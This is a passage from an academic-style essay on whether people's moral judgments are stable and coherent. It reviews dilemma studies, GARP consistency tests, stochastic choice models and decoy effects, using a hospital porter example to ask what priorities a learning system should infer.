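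People's judgments about dilemmas don't seem to be less stable than their judgments about other moral questions. The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66, well within the range that earlier researchers found for moral questionnaires. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, also found similar stability for dilemmas and for items from two such questionnaires.

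Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also wanted to find out whether people had changed their minds for a reason. If they had, a learning system should follow the later answer and discard the earlier one, which it shouldn't do if they were only wavering. The researchers brought 241 of the participants back for a third round after another week. Only 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. A liking for open-minded or effortful thinking predicted reversals weakly or not at all.

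Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also argue that the changes didn't generally last. If someone had reversed between the first two rounds, the odds that they would reverse again in the third were about five times as high. This is evidence of wavering, but weaker than it may appear. The overall reversal rate between the second and third rounds was 12%, so five times the odds means a chance of very roughly one in three. Most people who reversed may therefore have kept their new answer for at least another week. Someone answering at random would have reversed again half the time, while someone with a settled new conviction would almost never have done so. Three rounds are too few to tell which participants were wavering and which had changed their minds, and people can be wrong about why they changed an answer.

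### Coherence within a single sitting

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) tested 1,745 American adults and found their moral judgments very orderly (*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*). This suggests that people may have priorities even if their answers change from week to week.

Their dilemma concerns a war that country A is certain to win. Bombing country B's civilians would make B surrender sooner and so save soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if A doesn't bomb at all, and almost none if A kills 4 million civilians. Unlike most trolley problems, the dilemma allows compromises, such as sparing 2 million civilians and saving 3 million soldiers. Subjects chose what felt morally right in 21 scenarios with different numbers, then did so again after the story changed. For one group, the civilians now supported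 the war, and for another, the soldiers had volunteered. Half the subjects saw the two versions of the story in the opposite order.

The test of consistency is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, which economists use to check whether a series of choices could come from one fixed ranking. Take two scenarios:

| | Soldiers at risk | Civilians at risk | Soldiers saved per civilian killed | Choice |
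|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario | 7 million | 2 million | 3.5 | Spare all civilians |
| Second scenario | 4 million | 3 million | 1.33 | Save all soldiers |

In the first scenario, the subject chooses to have 2 million civilians and no soldiers live rather than 7 million soldiers. Since 7 million living soldiers are better than 4 million, the subject must also prefer saving 2 million civilians to saving 4 million soldiers. In the second scenario, the subject saves 4 million soldiers over 3 million civilians, and so must prefer saving 4 million soldiers to saving 2 million civilians. These preferences contradict each other. The subject refuses to kill one civilian to save 3.5 soldiers but would kill one to save 1.33.

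In general, let a scenario have $S$ soldiers and $C$ civilians at risk. An outcome with $c$ living civilians and $s$ living soldiers is within reach if

$$\frac{c}{C}+\frac{s}{S}\le 1$$

Choosing $x$ when $y$ is available reveals that $x$ is at least as right as $y$. If the left-hand side for $y$ is less than 1, so that the scenario allows something better than $y$, the choice reveals that $x$ is strictly better than $y$. A person violates GARP if a chain of choices reveals $x_1$ to be at least as right as $x_2$, $x_2$ at least as right as $x_3$, and so on up to $x_n$, while another choice reveals $x_n$ to be strictly better than $x_1$. Chains make the test demanding, and a person can commit up to 152 violations across 21 scenarios.

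In the original version of the story, where neither civilians nor soldiers were willing, 71% of subjects had no violations. The shares were 77% with willing civilians and 78% with willing soldiers. Guzmán and colleagues compared the subjects with several kinds of simulated chooser:

| Original version of the story | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 71% | 94% | 0 |
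| Subjects who chose a compromise at least once | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Consistent choosers with one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated choosers built from different subjects' answers | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Random choosers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |

The second row is more informative than the first because anyone who always spares all civilians or always saves all soldiers passes automatically. A strict order between the two norms would produce such answers, and 367 subjects gave the same extreme answer in all 42 scenarios.

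The fourth row matters most for merging data from several people. Guzmán and colleagues made each of these simulated choosers by drawing every answer at random from the answers of subjects who had faced that scenario. On average, they respond to the numbers just as the subjects do, but their median number of violations is 45, compared with zero for real subjects. As with the hundred porters, most of the contradictions appear only when someone combines different people's answers.

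Guzmán and colleagues also fitted one function to the average answers. Its estimated curvature makes it approximately

$$v(c,s)=\sqrt{\alpha c}+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)s}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of civilians. The square roots mean that each further million survivors of one kind adds less, which favours compromises. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.61 when nobody was willing, 0.49 when the civilians supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. With 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians at risk, the function's best outcome spares roughly 2.0, 1.6 and 2.9 million civilians respectively. It is a summary model, one that stands in for the separate models of many people. It recommends compromises on behalf of everyone, including the 29% of subjects who never made one.

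### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues present their results as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which holds that the prospect of harming an innocent person triggers an emotional reaction, while slower reasoning weighs costs and benefits. Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested that this emotional reaction works as an absolute demand that people can't weigh against anything else. If so, people should switch between extremes and never compromise, but 71% of the subjects chose a compromise in at least one version of the story.

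Greene objected that his theory doesn't rule out compromise and allows people to respond to the number of lives at stake. He pointed to earlier work in which emotional reactions and calculations of benefit are combined into one overall judgment. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answer that this misses their main point, which is that the theory would have to explain compromises that also satisfy GARP. They argue that responding to the numbers isn't enough, because the simulated choosers that did so had a median of 45 GARP violations. They also argue that the earlier work describes no process for finding the best available outcome.

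I find the reply only partly convincing. Each of those simulated choosers mixed the answers of many people. One person who combined emotion and calculation in a steady way would have far fewer violations than such a mixture, whether or not the brain contains a dedicated system for moral trade-offs. Guzmán and colleagues also claim too much when they say that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that respect GARP. Somebody who always spared half the civilians and saved half the soldiers would pass, apart from rounding to whole millions, because those choices maximize the product $c\times s$. Most subjects can't have followed this rule, since on average they saved a larger share of soldiers when each civilian's death saved more of them, but a passing score alone doesn't show how a person arrived at the answers.

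Most people's answers in one sitting fit some fixed ranking of outcomes, and a learning system can use this result without resolving the dispute over what produces the ranking.

### Orderly today, different on Thursday

The kidney study measures stability by comparing a person's answers to the same scenario on different days, whereas the war study uses GARP to compare a person's answers to different scenarios within about fifteen minutes. Guzmán and colleagues did show every scenario twice, but they changed who was willing, so they didn't measure whether a subject would repeat an answer when nothing had changed.

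A person can easily pass one test and fail the other. Suppose one kidney patient would gain ten more years of life than the other, who has waited four years longer. On Monday, a participant counts each year of waiting as worth two years of life, so the extra wait is worth eight years and the first patient gets the kidney. On Thursday, the participant counts each year of waiting as worth three years of life, so the extra wait is worth twelve and the second patient gets it. Monday's answers all fit one set of weights, and Thursday's all fit another. If the first patient would gain twenty more years instead of ten, the participant's choice would be the same on both days.

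This would produce the pattern in the data, where people's answers are consistent within a sitting, and across sittings stay steady on one-sided cases but reverse on close ones. It also fits the psychological theory of Guzmán and colleagues, who propose that people build a ranking on the spot for each situation and then let it fade. When the story changed, 78% of their subjects changed some of their answers, and most of those subjects remained consistent within each version. But it is reasonable to rank differently when the story changes, and this doesn't prove that people also build a different ranking when they meet the same story again.

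Wavering from one minute to the next may also play a part. GARP is good at detecting random answers but can miss small variations. For example, a subject who hesitates between sparing 2 and 3 million civilians may choose either without contradicting any other answer. The second kidney study could have separated wavering from drift, because each repeated pair appeared twice per session. Priorities would be drifting if people nearly always agreed with themselves within a session but not across days, and wavering if they disagreed with themselves just as much within a session. Boerstler and colleagues report only the combined figure, so distinguishing the two is left to formal models of random choice.

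The distinction affects how a system should collect its data. A hundred answers from one afternoon may give a clear set of weights that still misrepresents what the same person would have said the following week. Collecting ten answers on each of ten days would estimate each day's weights less precisely but give a better estimate of the person's weights overall.

### From answers to actions

All these participants judged imaginary cases. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that doctors or kidney patients might change their answers at a different rate than these participants, and for different reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take seriously the complaint that people don't engage with artificial dilemmas as they would with real ones. If that complaint is right, some of the reversals are measurement error, and people's real moral judgments are steadier than their survey answers.

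The researchers also asked what someone should do rather than what the participant would do. Guzmán and colleagues expect moral judgments to influence behaviour alongside other factors, such as temptation and fear of retaliation. For example, a porter may firmly believe that patients in the corridor come first but still push past them when the surgeon is shouting.

Behaviour could be either more or less consistent than survey answers. Habit might lead a porter to take the same quiet corridor every day, while tiredness or hurry might cause slips that nobody makes on a questionnaire with a confirmation button. Records of real deliveries would help, but unlike survey questions, the conditions in a corridor never repeat exactly, so an observer who sees a porter act differently can't be sure that the conflict was the same.

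## Which models of random choice describe one person's contradictory decisions?

Suppose a porter puts D (deliver on time) first on Monday and Y (yield to patients) first on Thursday, in what looks like the same conflict. A stochastic choice model can account for both decisions because it gives each action a probability instead of predicting one action. The four families of such models in common use differ in where the randomness enters: in the action, in the comparison between norms, in the priority order itself, or in which differences the porter notices.

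### Slips around a fixed order

In the slip model, the porter has one fixed order and goes against it with a constant probability $e$, which is below one half:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\begin{cases}1-e & \text{if the order puts }x\text{ above }y\\ e & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

One kind of model treats a contradiction as a mistake and assumes that the rarer action is always the mistaken one. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) notes that economists sometimes attribute such mistakes to a "trembling hand", but that people can also misread a case, misjudge it or forget part of it. His version of the model therefore gives each kind of choice its own error rate.

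A model that treats contradictory decisions as slips is plausible as long as slips are rare. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, find it unsatisfying for people who choose each option about half the time, because the error rate must then approach 50%.

### Noise on a difference in value

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that options have steady values which people perceive with some random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

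$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{v_x-v_y}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model, which Boerstler and colleagues fitted to their kidney data, and the closely related choice rule of Duncan Luce use a logistic curve instead:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_x-v_y)}}=\frac{w_x}{w_x+w_y},\qquad w=e^{v}$$

For two actions, the logistic model is the Boltzmann policy with $\beta$ absorbed into the values. The normal and logistic curves are nearly the same shape, so the choice between them rarely matters.

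In the value-noise model, contradictions arise when two options are close in value. Birnbaum's example is a choice between gold coins of 100 and 105 grams. Someone who lifts each coin once will judge the lighter one to be heavier about 20% of the time. With coins of 100 and 200 grams, hardly anybody would make that mistake.

### A fresh order each time

In the random-order model, nobody makes mistakes. On each occasion the porter draws a whole order and acts on it perfectly, so the probability of putting $x$ first is the total probability of the orders that rank $x$ above $y$:

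$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\sum_{\succ\,:\;x\succ y}P(\succ)$$

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this model with a professor who meets a student at whichever of three places is nearest. She teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so her choices vary, but each one follows a proper ranking by distance. In this model, a person who contradicts herself has really changed her priorities, however briefly.

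Three norms have six possible orders, but ten norms have more than 3.6 million, far too many to estimate one by one. Two standard distributions need only a few numbers. The Plackett–Luce distribution fills the order from the top, picking each next norm with a probability proportional to its weight:

$$P(x\succ y\succ z)=\frac{w_x}{w_x+w_y+w_z}\cdot\frac{w_y}{w_y+w_z}$$

The Mallows distribution starts from a central order and makes other orders less likely the more pairs they reverse:

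$$P(\succ)=\frac{\phi^{\,d(\succ,\succ_0)}}{Z},\qquad 0<\phi<1$$

Here $\succ_0$ is the central order, $d$ counts the pairs that an order ranks differently from the central order, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the central order is D, Y, Q and $\phi$ is one half, the porter acts on D, Y, Q 38% of the time and on the reverse order 5% of the time.

Some theories of grammar describe a close parallel to norm conflicts. In these theories, pronunciation depends on ranked constraints, and speakers violate a lower constraint to satisfy a higher one. To explain why one speaker may use two forms of the same word, Boersma and Hayes (2001) gave each constraint a position on a numerical scale and added normally distributed noise to every position each time the speaker talks. The noisy positions determine a strict order for that utterance. Constraints often swap places when their original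 positions are close, but almost never when they are far apart.

Their learning method compares the form the model produces with the form the learner hears. If the two differ, it moves the constraints that the heard form violates down a little and those that the model's form violates up a little. They used it to reproduce how often Finnish speakers use competing genitive plurals. Someone could learn from porters in the same way, with norms in place of constraints.

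### Differences too small to count

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares much more about intelligence than about experience. Because test scores are unreliable, the employer decides by experience when two applicants' IQs differ by three points or less, and by IQ otherwise. Suppose Ann has an IQ of 118 and six years of experience, Ben has 120 and four years, and Cleo has 122 and two years. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Cleo for their experience, but Cleo to Ann for her intelligence. The employer's rule, which Tversky calls a lexicographic semiorder, produces this cycle without any randomness.

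Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, add noise to this idea. Let $r_i(x)$ be how well action $x$ does on the $i$-th norm in the order, $\varepsilon_i$ the threshold below which differences tend not to count, and $\alpha_i$ how sharply the person applies that threshold. The probability that $x$ looks clearly better than $y$ on norm $i$ is

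$$P(x\succ_i y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\left(r_i(x)-r_i(y)-\varepsilon_i\right)}}$$

The probability that the two look equal on norm $i$, written $P(x\equiv_i y)$, is whatever remains after subtracting $P(x\succ_i y)$ and $P(y\succ_i x)$ from one. The person works down the order until some norm shows a clear difference:

$$P(x\succ y)=\sum_{i}P(x\succ_i y)\prod_{j<i}P(x\equiv_j y)$$

If no norm decides between the options, the simulations of Hüyük and colleagues break the tie at random. In the threshold model, contradictory decisions usually mean that a difference was close to a threshold, so the person noticed it on one occasion but not the other.

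Their method learns the order and the thresholds from choices alone. They applied it to records of American liver transplants, with 4,070 patients and about 2.45 million comparisons between possible recipients. The two criteria were need (how soon a patient would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many extra days a transplant would give). A value-noise model fitted to the same records made one day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. The threshold model put need first, and Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days.

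That conclusion means only that the needier patient is more likely than not to be preferred. According to the fitted formula, if the other patient would benefit enormously, the needier patient's chance of being preferred reaches 90% only when the difference in need is about 220 days. The order also describes an institution more than a person, because American hospitals receive offers of livers for their sickest patients first, and clinicians may then turn an offer down in the hope of a better match. Hüyük and colleagues say the randomness in their model can represent one inconsistent person or a group that disagrees, so a good fit doesn't reveal which produced the data.

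### Raising the stakes

Suppose a porter puts D first 65% of the time when waiting for one patient would make the blood two minutes late. All four models can match this figure, but they make different predictions when the stakes change:

| Delay if the porter waits | Patients in the way | Slips | Random order | Value noise | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 65% | 65% | 50% | 1% |
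| 2 minutes | 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 4 minutes | 1 | 65% | 65% | 86% | 100% |
| 4 minutes | 12 | 65% | 65% | 1% | 100% |

The value-noise column assumes that one patient matters as much as one minute. The threshold column assumes that D comes first but that the porter tends to ignore delays under about 1.9 minutes. In the columns for slips and random orders, every order is strict, so the size of the violation makes no difference.

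The last row is the most informative. A porter who weighs the norms against each other will give way to a large enough crowd, but once the delay is long enough to count, a porter who follows a threshold won't give way to a crowd of any size. If only the delay varies, both curves rise, so an observer might not be able to tell which kind of porter they are watching.

The kidney study is evidence against a constant slip rate, because participants went against their usual answer far more often on the controversial pairs than on the one-sided ones. The value-noise and threshold models both predict this. A random-order model could also explain it if people drew a set of weights each time instead of a strict order, because a large enough difference between the options would then lead to the same choice under almost any weights.

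Slips and random strict orders make identical predictions in the table. Repeating the same conflict doesn't distinguish them, so an observer has to look at several conflicts together.

### One porter in a circle

Suppose one porter repeatedly faces all three of the hospital's conflicts, with the stakes held constant. He puts D above Y 65% of the time, Y above Q (keep quiet near wards) 75% of the time, and Q above D 60% of the time. These percentages are the same as those for the hundred porters.

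They violate a condition called weak stochastic transitivity:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)\ge\tfrac12\ \text{ and }\ P(y\text{ over }z)\ge\tfrac12\ \Rightarrow\ P(x\text{ over }z)\ge\tfrac12$$

The porter usually puts D above Y and Y above Q, so he should put D above Q at least half the time, but he does so only 40% of the time.

A fixed order with slips fails here for the same reason as it did for the hundred porters: in at least one kind of conflict, he would have to slip more often than not. Value noise fails even more clearly, because two of the figures determine the third. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply:

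$$\frac{0.65}{0.35}\times\frac{0.75}{0.25}\approx5.6$$

This means he should put D above Q 85% of the time. Thurstone's formula gives 86%.

The random-order model has to meet a different condition, the triangle inequality:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)+P(y\text{ over }z)-P(x\text{ over }z)\le1$$

The inequality holds because any order that puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ also puts $x$ above $z$. Each individual order therefore satisfies it, and so does any mixture of orders. For the porter, the left-hand side is 0.65 + 0.75 − 0.40 = 1, so the model only just fits. If he had put Q above D 61% of the time, no mixture of orders would match his record.

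Because his percentages are exactly at the limit, only one mixture of orders fits them: D, Y, Q on 40% of occasions; Y, Q, D on 35%; and Q, D, Y on 25%. If he put Q above D only 55% of the time, many mixtures would fit, and we couldn't tell from the percentages which one he was using.

The mixture must also be able to give the orders any probabilities. The Plackett–Luce and Mallows distributions and the linguists' noisy ranking all draw a whole order each time, but an analyst who chose one of them for convenience would rule out the porter's cycle in advance. Plackett–Luce gives the same pairwise probabilities as Bradley–Terry. The majorities in a Mallows distribution always follow the central order, and in the linguists' model the norm with the higher position always wins more than half the time.

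Choices can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a second professor, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Each majority fits the order A, B, C. But 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, so no mixture of orders can produce these choices. A fixed order with slip rates of 10%, 10% and 30% can.

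The threshold model can't reproduce the porter's percentages if each norm has the same stake in every conflict. Suppose his order is D, Y, Q. He puts D above Q only 40% of the time, so he notices the delay at most that often. He puts D above Y 65% of the time, so at least 25 points must come from occasions when he notices neither the delay nor the patient and chooses at random. For that to happen often enough, he must miss the patient most of the time. But then he would put Y above Q at most 58% of the time, and he actually does so 75% of the time. The other five orders fail for similar reasons.

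Unequal stakes can easily produce a cycle. Suppose he ranks D above Y and Y above Q, but ignores delays of under a minute. If conflicts between D and Y involve three-minute delays and conflicts between D and Q involve thirty-second delays, he will choose D over Y, Y over Q and Q over D. An observer who recorded which norm he followed, but not how late the blood would have been, would see a cycle even though his order never changed.

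A cycle can also arise by chance in a small sample. If the porter were indifferent in all three conflicts and faced each of them an odd number of times, his majority choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time. Twenty repeats is still a small sample, since a fair coin lands heads 12 or more times in 20 tosses about 25% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that tests of weak stochastic transitivity can produce many false alarms when people choose each option about half the time.

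### What percentages conceal

Birnbaum's main objection to the triangle inequality is that someone whose priorities really are circular can satisfy it. Suppose that in 60% of his shifts the porter puts D above Y, Y above Q and Q above D, and in another 20% he reverses all three choices. In 15% of shifts he follows the order Y, D, Q, and in the last 5% he follows D, Q, Y. His totals are again 65, 75 and 60%, although his priorities were circular in four shifts out of five.

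The remedy is to keep the choices from each shift together. If he faces each conflict once per shift, the share of shifts with the pattern D above Y, Y above Q and Q above D depends on how he decides:

| How the porter decides | Share of shifts with this pattern |
|---|---|
| He draws one order at the start of each shift | 0% |
| He draws a new order for every conflict | 29% |
| He goes in circles as just described | 60% |

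The 29% is 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.60. Even if a porter follows a proper order in every action, their choices will often look circular if that order changes between conflicts.

Repeating each conflict within a shift adds a measure of slips. Birnbaum's true-and-error model assumes that a person's priorities stay fixed within a block of choices and may differ between blocks, while slips occur independently. If the porter truly puts D first in a share $p$ of his shifts and slips with probability $e$, then over two deliveries in the same shift

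$$P(\text{D first both times})=p(1-e)^2+(1-p)e^2$$

$$P(\text{a different action each time})=2e(1-e)$$

If he changes his action within a shift 18% of the time, his slip rate is 10%. To put D first 65% of the time overall, he must then hold that priority in about 69% of his shifts. If he instead drew a new order for every delivery, he would change his action within a shift 45.5% of the time.

This model allows the porter's priorities to be circular, which the plain random-order model rules out. An observer can estimate how often they are circular, along with how often the other patterns occur. Researchers could estimate slips in the same way from the repeats within each session of the second kidney study.

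### Do individual people have circular priorities?

Tversky set out to find people who do. He offered students pairs of gambles from the following set:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a black sector on a disc, so neighbouring chances were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some students to ignore these small differences and pick the bigger prize, but to pick the better chance when comparing a with e. After a first session with 18 Harvard undergraduates, he invited back the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They made each of the ten comparisons 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles in between to make the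 repeats harder to remember.

Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. One student preferred a to b 75% of the time, b to c 85%, c to d 80% and d to e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. In an interview afterwards, another student described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind, but doubted it could lead to circular preferences.

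Tversky also tested 36 new students. With the original gambles, 13 of them met the criterion he had used to select the eight. When he doubled the steps between the chances, making them easier to notice, only six did.

Regenwetter and colleagues point out that violating weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show that anyone had circular preferences at any moment, because a student who switched between non-circular rankings from week to week could produce the same totals. They add that Tversky's statistical test was wrong. When Iverson and Falmagne corrected it in 1985, only one of the violations remained significant.

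They then tested the triangle inequality on Tversky's data. Six of the eight students violated it, but only one significantly. In their own experiment, 18 undergraduates, not selected for any pattern of choices, chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair. One of the three sets of gambles was a modern-dollar version of Tversky's. Of the 54 records, one per student for each set, 23 fitted a mixture of orders perfectly and only two violated it significantly, both from the same person. In simulations, the test detected 77% of random alternatives to the model, so it wasn't too weak to find violations.

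The test treats repeated choices as independent draws with fixed probabilities, and Birnbaum doubts that they are. He compared the 20 rounds of choices in the new data and found that, for 15 of the 18 participants, rounds further apart in time were less alike. Their preferences seem to have drifted during the experiment. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defend the original analysis in *Birnbaum's (2012) statistical tests of independence have unknown Type-I error rates*. They ran 540 tests of independence, one for each person and pair of gambles, and about 3% were significant, which is no more than chance would produce. They add that Birnbaum's follow-up paper tested only a third of the data, and that the same tests gave different results on the rest.

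However, a slow drift would be easy to miss with just 20 choices per test, so both sides may be right about their own figures. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, a rejoinder to Cha and colleagues, reports that they conceded the logical point that a method based on percentages alone misdiagnoses some of the circular examples Birnbaum constructed.

Still, the two camps largely agree about Tversky's gambles. Birnbaum thinks most people have a single order of preference and sometimes choose against it by mistake. In an experiment he ran with Gutierrez on similar gambles, he estimated that only about 1% of participants had truly circular preferences over the three gambles he analysed.

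The latest large reanalysis, *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), is less favorable to transitive models. It compared two models that allow cycles, using Tversky's data and four replications. In the first, differences below a threshold have no effect. In the second, all differences are weighed against each other, but the effect of a difference can grow out of proportion to its size, so a double step in the chance of winning can count for more than two single steps. The second model did significantly better than the threshold model for about 20% of participants. Among participants whose data strongly supported a version of the second model that allows violations of transitivity, most also showed strong evidence against transitive models. The paper also reports that earlier analyses of the replications found strong evidence against the triangle inequality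 for about a quarter of participants.

Violations of the triangle inequality still don't prove that anyone's preferences form a cycle, since a fixed order with uneven slip rates can cause them, as with the professor who chose A over C only 70% of the time. But people do seem to have cyclic preferences when researchers design the options to provoke them. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based their lotteries on a mathematical paradox. Suppose one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars with equal chances, another pays 1, 6 or 8, and a third pays 3, 5 or 7. The first has a 5 in 9 chance of paying more than the second, and the same is true of the second against the third and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

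Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern over such lotteries, even after considering noise as an explanation. Birnbaum reanalysed their data with his own model, and Butler says the results generally support the original finding (*Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, 2020).

All of these experiments concern gambles, so they don't show how often people have circular priorities among norms. But they do suggest that changing priorities, unequal stakes and too few repeats are each more likely than a circular priority to explain a cycle in one porter's record, unless the cycle also appears within single shifts more often than slips would produce it.

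### Which order to extract

If the porter's contradictions are slips, the right order is the one that most of his actions follow. A robot should then follow that order every time, and will keep to the porter's priorities better than he does. More data makes us more certain of this order.

If the contradictions come from noise on values, a robot should learn the weights of the norms and not just their order. How far the porter's choices between two norms are from a 50% split is evidence of how much more one matters than the other, and a strict ranking discards that evidence. In each case, the robot should take the action with more weight behind it. It may then act the same way every time in a conflict where the porter varies, but only when the difference between the actions is small by the porter's own standards.

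If a person acts on different orders at random, there is no single order to find. The porter whose choices form a circle acts most often on the order D, Y, Q, but a robot that always used this order would go against his usual choice in conflicts between Q and D. It would match 60% of his decisions, assuming the three conflicts were equally common. Choosing one order for him means merging several, as it would for a group of people. Fitting a value-noise model instead hides this problem, because its weights would again imply the order Y, D, Q, which he never acts on in the one mixture of orders that fits his decisions.

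In the threshold model, a robot needs the thresholds as well as the order. A robot given only the order, with D before Y, would push a patient aside to save one second. The porter wouldn't, because he doesn't count one second as a delay.

Sometimes the porter can't decide, but has to choose anyway in a corridor, as do participants in most experiments. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise studies that force a choice between two options, because someone with no preference must then produce data that look like a preference. They recommend letting people say that they are indifferent. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh and colleagues, 2020) goes further and treats indecision as behaviour to explain, with several possible causes, rather than as a missing answer.

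The cause affects what a system should learn. If shortening the delay by a few seconds is enough to make an undecided porter wait, he was facing a tie, and equal weights describe him well. If he still can't choose, the change may have been too small for him to notice, so the observer should try a larger one. If he remains undecided over a wide range of delays, a partial order that leaves D and Y unranked describes him better, because equal weights would let a robot decide cases that he can't.

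AI models trained on people's answers don't easily learn when to be undecided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares the judgments of people and AI models on who should receive a kidney, with "undecided" as a possible answer. Extra training on human answers brought the models' judgments closer to people's and made the models undecided more often, but not reliably in the right cases. The paper suggests training models to match the whole distribution of human answers instead of predicting one answer per case.

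## When does the situation, not the person's priorities, explain a contradiction?

The models of random choice treat Monday's delivery and Thursday's as the same conflict, but something may have changed in between. On Thursday the porter may have had an extra route to choose from, the patient in theatre may have been bleeding heavily, or the porter may have changed his mind on Wednesday. An extra route that he doesn't take shouldn't affect whether he puts D (deliver on time) above Y (yield to patients), but heavy bleeding arguably should. If he has changed his mind, Monday's choice is out of date. A learning system that treats all these changes as noise will average over priorities that the porter holds quite firmly. If it treats them all as meaningful, it will infer moral views from irrelevant details such as the number of routes.

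### A third route

Suppose two equally quiet routes lead to the theatre. By the main corridor, the blood arrives one minute late and four patients have to step aside. By the back corridor, it arrives four minutes late and one patient has to step aside. Then the hospital opens another route. Research on choice, mostly about consumer goods and gambles, suggests three context effects, depending on what the new route is like:

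| Effect | New route | Relation to the old routes | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Basement: 5 minutes late, 2 patients | Worse than the back corridor on both norms | The back corridor gains on the main one |
| Compromise | Garden path: 7 minutes late, no patients | Makes the back corridor the middle option | The back corridor gains on the main one |
| Similarity | Parallel corridor: 1 minute late, 4 patients | Matches the main corridor | The main corridor loses more than the back one |

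All three violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a choice between two options should not depend on a third. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, call it one of the most fundamental principles of rational choice theory. For probabilities, it means that the ratio between two options stays the same in every set $S$ that contains both:

$$\frac{P(x\mid S)}{P(y\mid S)}=\frac{P(x\mid\{x,y\})}{P(y\mid\{x,y\})}$$

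Say the porter takes the main corridor on 60% of runs and the back corridor on 40%. Once the basement opens, he takes the main corridor on 40%, the back corridor on 55% and the basement on 5%. The ratio of main to back has fallen from 1.5 to 0.73. (The shift is larger than experiments usually find.)

The Boltzmann policy can't produce this, because its ratio depends only on the costs of the two routes. If we fit it anyway, with $\beta=1$ and weights that sum to one, the runs from before the basement opened give D a weight of 0.57 and Y a weight of 0.43. The later runs give 0.48 and 0.52. Opening a route the porter hardly ever takes has reversed the learned order of the two norms.

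### Decoys in moral choices

Hao and Lewis tested whether the attraction effect occurs in moral choices. In one experiment, 51 students chose among three rescue plans after a hurricane. Plan A had a 40% chance of saving 25 people and plan B a 30% chance of saving 33. The third plan was a decoy, either slightly worse than A (a 40% chance of saving 22) or slightly worse than B (a 25% chance of saving 33). Each student answered ten pairs of such questions, in random order, and the two questions in a pair differed only in the decoy.

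Most students chose the same plan both times. Some reversed with the decoys, choosing A when the decoy was worse than A and B when it was worse than B, and others reversed against them. If students were only wavering, half of the reversals should have gone with the decoys. The actual share was 84% for decoys that were worse on one attribute and 76% for decoys that were worse on both. In a control condition, where the third plan was worse than both A and B, the share was 33%.

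The paper is less clear about how common reversals were. The rate is 10 to 15% of pairs in the text, but a later analysis gives an average of 20%. The control condition has the fewest reversals in the text but the most in the appendix. The direction of the reversals is therefore better evidence than their number.

Two larger experiments used more varied dilemmas. In one dilemma, which is close to the porter's, someone must send medical supplies to a village and can choose a faster vehicle that pollutes more or a slower one that pollutes less. In the first of these experiments, 475 people answered two versions of each dilemma on different days. When the decoys were worse on one attribute, choices reversed in the direction the decoys favored in 22% of pairs and in the opposite direction in 15%. When the decoys were worse on both attributes, both figures were 23%, so there was no overall effect.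 The medical delivery dilemma showed an attraction effect with either kind of decoy. Two dilemmas about paying more for goods from companies that treat their workers well showed the opposite effect.

Hao and Lewis then widened the price differences in those two dilemmas and gave the revised set to 456 new participants, who answered both versions in one sitting. In the boots dilemma, the share of reversals that went with a one-attribute decoy rose from 24% to 82%. Reversals overall became rarer, probably because people remembered their earlier answers. Telling half the participants that some options would be plainly worse than others made no difference.

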